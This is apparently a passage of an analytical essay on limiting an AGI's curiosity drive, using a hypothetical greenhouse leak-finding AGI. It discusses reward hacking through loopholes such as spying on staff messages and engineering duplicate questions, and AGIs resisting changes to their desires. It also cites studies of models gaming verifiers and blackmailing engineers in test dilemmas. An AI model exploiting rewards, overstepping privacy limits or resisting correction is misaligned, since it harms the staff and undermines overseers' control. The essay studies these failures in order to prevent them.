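- to do whatever the classifier accepts as work on leaks

While the AGI is still looking for the leak, all four desires lead to similar behaviour and similar rewards, but only the first gives it a reason to stop once it has found the leak.

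Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

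The agent's value function made a similar mistake, rating the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was there. It gave its highest rating to the spot just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the agent did so all 114 times it got there. The value function therefore didn't predict exactly what the agent would do. Similarly, the company might not be able to tell whether the greenhouse AGI will respect a limit just by inspecting its value function.

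Another of their experiments is a closer analogy to wanting too much information. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. An AGI that always needed more information in training might likewise keep collecting it after it has enough.

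In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a language model that asked questions even when it needed no more information. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher learned to ask these questions from the examples in its prompt, not from a curiosity reward.

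More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The company could also include many cases in which the AGI already knows the answer and gets no reward for further work. But the company can include only the cases it thinks of, and a general learner will eventually meet others.

### If desires keep updating

Further learning corrects some of these mistakes. If the AGI keeps studying plumbing after it has found the leak, it gets no reward for doing so and comes to value that activity less. Byrnes expects an AGI's desires to fit its reward function more and more closely as it learns. The reward function contains errors, however, and the desires come to fit those too, a danger he calls over-sculpting. He compares the AGI to a boat steering towards a radio beacon that stands on jagged rocks.

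The greenhouse reward has several loopholes:

- The AGI can read the staff's private messages and file the work as a search for witnesses to the leak.
- It can keep a question open by making itself less certain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains language models to search for information about a set answer, notes that misleading documents can increase a model's uncertainty. If the reward code ignores such losses and applies the cap to net progress, the AGI can earn the same bits repeatedly.
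- It can persuade staff to post the same question in ten different wordings. If all ten are open at once and each has its own cap, one set of tests earns 30 units instead of 3.

The AGI could learn to use a loophole without understanding the reward code. Suppose ordinary work on a question earns 3 units, and the AGI already values it at 3. Work on a question that happens to have two wordings earns 6, but the AGI has never tried this, so its value starts at zero. If α is 0.1, then after n accidental attempts the value is

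V = 6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 1.6 after three attempts and 3.1 after seven. From then on, the AGI prefers duplicate questions and has a reason to encourage staff to post them.

Language models already exploit faults of this general kind. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learn to satisfy an automatic checker without doing the reasoning it is supposed to test. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an agent may call a search tool because training rewarded the call, then guess the answer from what it already believed. Such an agent would appear curious without learning anything.

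*InfoPO* (2026) is closer to the greenhouse case because it trains a language model with a reward for information. The reward depends on how much a user's reply changes what the model is likely to do next. A model might therefore ask "Could you tell me more?" to get a long reply that changes its predictions a lot but doesn't contain the fact it needs. To check for this, the researchers compared broad questions with targeted ones, such as a request for an order number, and controlled for reply length. A designer could use a similar test to check whether a domain restriction favours relevant questions or just users who give long replies.

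Continued learning can also correct a mistake too late. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees in a small grid world where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent first learned to chop efficiently and usually cut down every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

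Byrnes makes the same point about an AGI that copies itself out of a laboratory or edits its own reward function. A bad reward afterwards may come too late to change what it wants. Once the greenhouse AGI has published the staff's messages, learning that it should not have done so can't make them private again.

Byrnes also thinks a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse. He argues that if a reward depends only on what an AGI visibly does, punishing it for lying may teach it to avoid getting caught. He therefore thinks a safe AGI trained by reinforcement learning needs rewards that also depend on what it is thinking, as human compassion does. Curiosity also depends on an agent's thoughts, but it isn't concern for people, and capping it can't change that.

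### If updating stops

The company could stop updating the AGI's desires while still letting it learn about the world. If it stopped after the third accidental attempt, the AGI would value duplicate questions at 1.6 and still prefer ordinary work. Byrnes thinks pausing some updates can help with loopholes, but stopping all of them at a set time is too crude.

One reason is that the AGI may not learn the intended desire first. Byrnes doubts, for example, that "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". In the greenhouse, "work the classifier accepts" might be easier to learn than "work about leaks", because the classifier's decision affects every reward.

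The result could also depend on what the AGI learned before it got the curiosity reward. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two language models adopted different values after identical alignment training, because they had earlier trained on documents that described different intended values. Two AGIs with the same curiosity reward might also form different ideas of where their domain ends. The company might prevent this by training the AGI on documents that explain the boundary before giving it the curiosity reward.

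Byrnes's account of compassion suggests a more selective approach. He thinks the brain learns to recognise people from faces, voices and other direct signs, and stops updating this recogniser when nobody is present, though it still responds to thoughts about people far away. The company could similarly update the AGI's "about leaks" recogniser only on cases a person has checked. The AGI could then no longer train the recogniser to accept its own labels, but it would still have to apply the recogniser to new cases.

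*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) uses the term "concept extrapolation" for safely extending concepts learned in training to new environments. Byrnes considers failure to do this the main danger of "under-sculpting", his term for when desires stop updating too soon or too often. A concept is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AGI learns, so even if the company freezes how much the AGI wants to work on leaks, what counts as a leak may change.

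### When the question stops making sense

Suppose the AGI asks which of eight valves is leaking and discovers that none of them is. The valves are connected in a ring, and the water is coming from one of the eight joints between neighbouring valves. The AGI's question wrongly assumed that one of the valves was leaking.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this sort of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. When the agent replaces that model, a goal defined in the old one may have no clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have a goal that depends on how atoms move. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects.

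De Blanc proposes translating the goal. A mapping φ gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state is then

new value(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × old value(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a mapping in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can predict the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would using the new model directly. The total error is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences.

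De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first thinks the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the translation would have made the middle position about half as good as the new second position.

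The AGI could translate its question about the valves in several ways. At the start, each joint is equally likely to be the faulty one.

| Meaning of the old question | Uncertainty at the start | Uncertainty after finding the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Each joint counts as the valve on its left | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Each joint counts half as each neighbouring valve | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| "Why is water escaping?", with a million equally likely causes | 19.9 bits | 16.9 bits |

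Under the first translation, the AGI finds the joint and stops. Under the second, it can know exactly where the water is coming from and still assign equal probability to two valves. Its uncertainty then never falls below 0.1 bits, and it has gained only 2 of the 3 bits the cap allows. An ideal agent that valued only information would recognize that it could gain nothing more. But if the AGI has learned to want the question closed, it may keep testing or even break a valve to create a definite answer.

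Under the third translation, the AGI reaches the 3-bit cap when it finds the joint. It stops there if its desire includes the cap, but if it has learned only to continue until it is nearly certain, it still has almost 17 bits to investigate. The AGI might also find no translation and lose interest in the leak, which would be safe but not very useful.

De Blanc imagines programmers using the method to translate a goal into every possible model before they turn the agent on. But nobody could list in advance all the models a general learner might form. The method is also ad hoc, works only for certain kinds of model and would take too much computation for large ones.

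An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal depends only on its inputs, as AIXI's does, because the inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may manipulate it. The greenhouse company has the same choice. If the classifier keeps shaping the AGI's desires, it will still work after the discovery about the joints, but the AGI will still be able to exploit its loopholes. If the company relies on the AGI's own idea of a leak, it has to trust the AGI to translate that idea into its new model.

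People may overestimate how well an AGI would extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. Byrnes argues that when people ask whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing", they consult their own feelings about it, so the concept seems to extend well. An AGI without those feelings would lack that guide. Similarly, a plumber who finds the faulty joint knows the question is settled because the purpose was to stop the water, but an AGI that wanted only the information would have no such purpose to judge by.

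Some of Byrnes's readers reply that current language models already apply human values to unfamiliar cases quite well. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine at this, but he thinks this is mainly because they learn from human writing, which he expects future AIs to rely on less. He also notes that the internet is full of science fiction, so a case that sounds strange may not be new to a language model. The readers are probably right about the greenhouse, since people have written a lot about joints and valves. Their reply is weaker when an AGI discovers something nobody has written about.

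The AGI could also ask the staff what they meant. Armstrong and colleagues tested this approach in CoinRun. Their agent looked at 50 new levels without reward and formed two hypotheses about its goal: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures, which gave the agent one bit of information. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, 59.1% for a standard agent, and 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right.

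This is encouraging because one bit of feedback was enough to choose the right goal. But there were only two hypotheses, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The greenhouse AGI would also have to notice that its question had become ambiguous and be willing to ask before acting.

### Whether the agent would protect its limits

An AGI might want to keep the limited desire it already has. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change what it wants. If it cared about the staff's privacy, for example, it might never try the loophole that involves their messages, so it would never learn how much reward that brings. Byrnes expects AGIs with goals about the distant future to resist changes to their desires by default, though he doesn't think this is inevitable.

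A cap on curiosity gives an AGI little reason to protect the cap itself. If the cap is 3 bits, a fourth bit has no value to the AGI, but it isn't bad either. Suppose the AGI has a 90% chance of gaining its 3 bits as it is, and a 95% chance if it becomes endlessly curious and therefore tests more thoroughly. By its present values, the change is worth an extra 0.15 bits. It would reject the change only if it had some other reason to, such as concern for the people it might later spy on.

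A commenter on Byrnes's account gives the related example of someone whose quickest way to work goes through a smelly passage, and who dislikes the smell but doesn't mind wearing a mask. A desire that acts only in the moment doesn't necessarily make an agent try to preserve it. An AGI that loses interest whenever it answers a question might be just as willing to adopt a plan that keeps it from losing interest.

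The AGI may also protect the wrong desire. If it has learned to want whatever the classifier accepts, it has a reason to avoid training that would teach it to care only about leaks. Resistance to change helps the company only if the AGI learns the right limit before it can resist training.

### Limits outside the learner

The company could instead rely on limits that don't depend on the AGI's concept of a leak. It could switch off the curiosity reward or restrict the AGI's computing time, money and access to equipment.

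Switching off the reward works gradually if the AGI's desires continue to update. With a reward of zero and a learning rate of 0.1, an activity loses 10% of its value each time the AGI tries it, so a value of 3 falls below 0.3 after 22 attempts. If the company freezes the AGI's desires when it switches off the reward, the value stays at 3 and the AGI remains curious, even though both steps may seem cautious.

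Some desires might also survive further updates. Byrnes describes how a prediction in the brain can trigger the reaction it predicts. If thinking about spiders produces fear, thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not remove the fear. An AGI built this way could stay curious without any outside reward, much as Ady and colleagues' agent kept its preference for the place that raised questions.

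A fixed budget is more dependable because the AGI can't get more computing time by redefining a leak. But the AGI might still try to get around the budget, and a budget doesn't make it use its resources well.

### Evidence from language models

None of these experiments tests a limited curiosity drive in a general agent. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether a language model can keep to a limit it has been told about, which is a simpler skill. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. The models could see their earlier actions and rewards throughout.

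In one task, each model had to keep a level close to a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could raise the level but not lower it, so it sometimes had to wait. Both models mostly succeeded. They had much more trouble managing two independent levels, and often raised one far beyond its target.

In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 and finished 10,978 above it. By step 99, it was adding 325 units at a time, which earned it 325 points, but the penalty for exceeding the target was more than 100,000 points per step. In another run, the same model kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps before one began to climb, and that level finished 227 above its target.

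In a different task, the model could add at most ten units per step, divided between two totals, and had to keep the totals balanced. The program rejected any answer above ten, so the limit held. But in one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total at almost every step from step 11 onwards, and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Reminding the models to balance the totals improved their results but didn't prevent every failure. The greenhouse AGI could similarly stay within a budget while using all of it on one valve.

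Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied patterns in their own earlier actions or fallen back on maximising a single number. They chose examples that illustrate the failures and didn't report how often these happened. The models are much weaker than current ones, though *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes drifting from the original goal as a known problem in long tasks. *BioBlue* shows that a model can understand a limit and still fail to keep it, but it didn't train the models on these rewards, so it doesn't show whether training would build the limit into a model's desires.

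In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far trained behaviour carries over to new situations. They put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

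The researchers also trained a model on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of these examples produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas closer to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

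These results support explaining to the greenhouse AGI why its curiosity has limits, instead of only rewarding it for stopping. If it understood that the staff want the leak stopped and their messages kept private, it might realise that it can stop investigating once it finds the faulty joint. But the experiments tested whether models refuse to do harmful things, and an AGI might be less successful at applying a limit on curiosity to new situations.

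Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards when training encourages it. If duplicate questions still earned the AGI twice as much reward, the company would be explaining a limit to the AGI while rewarding it for ignoring that limit.
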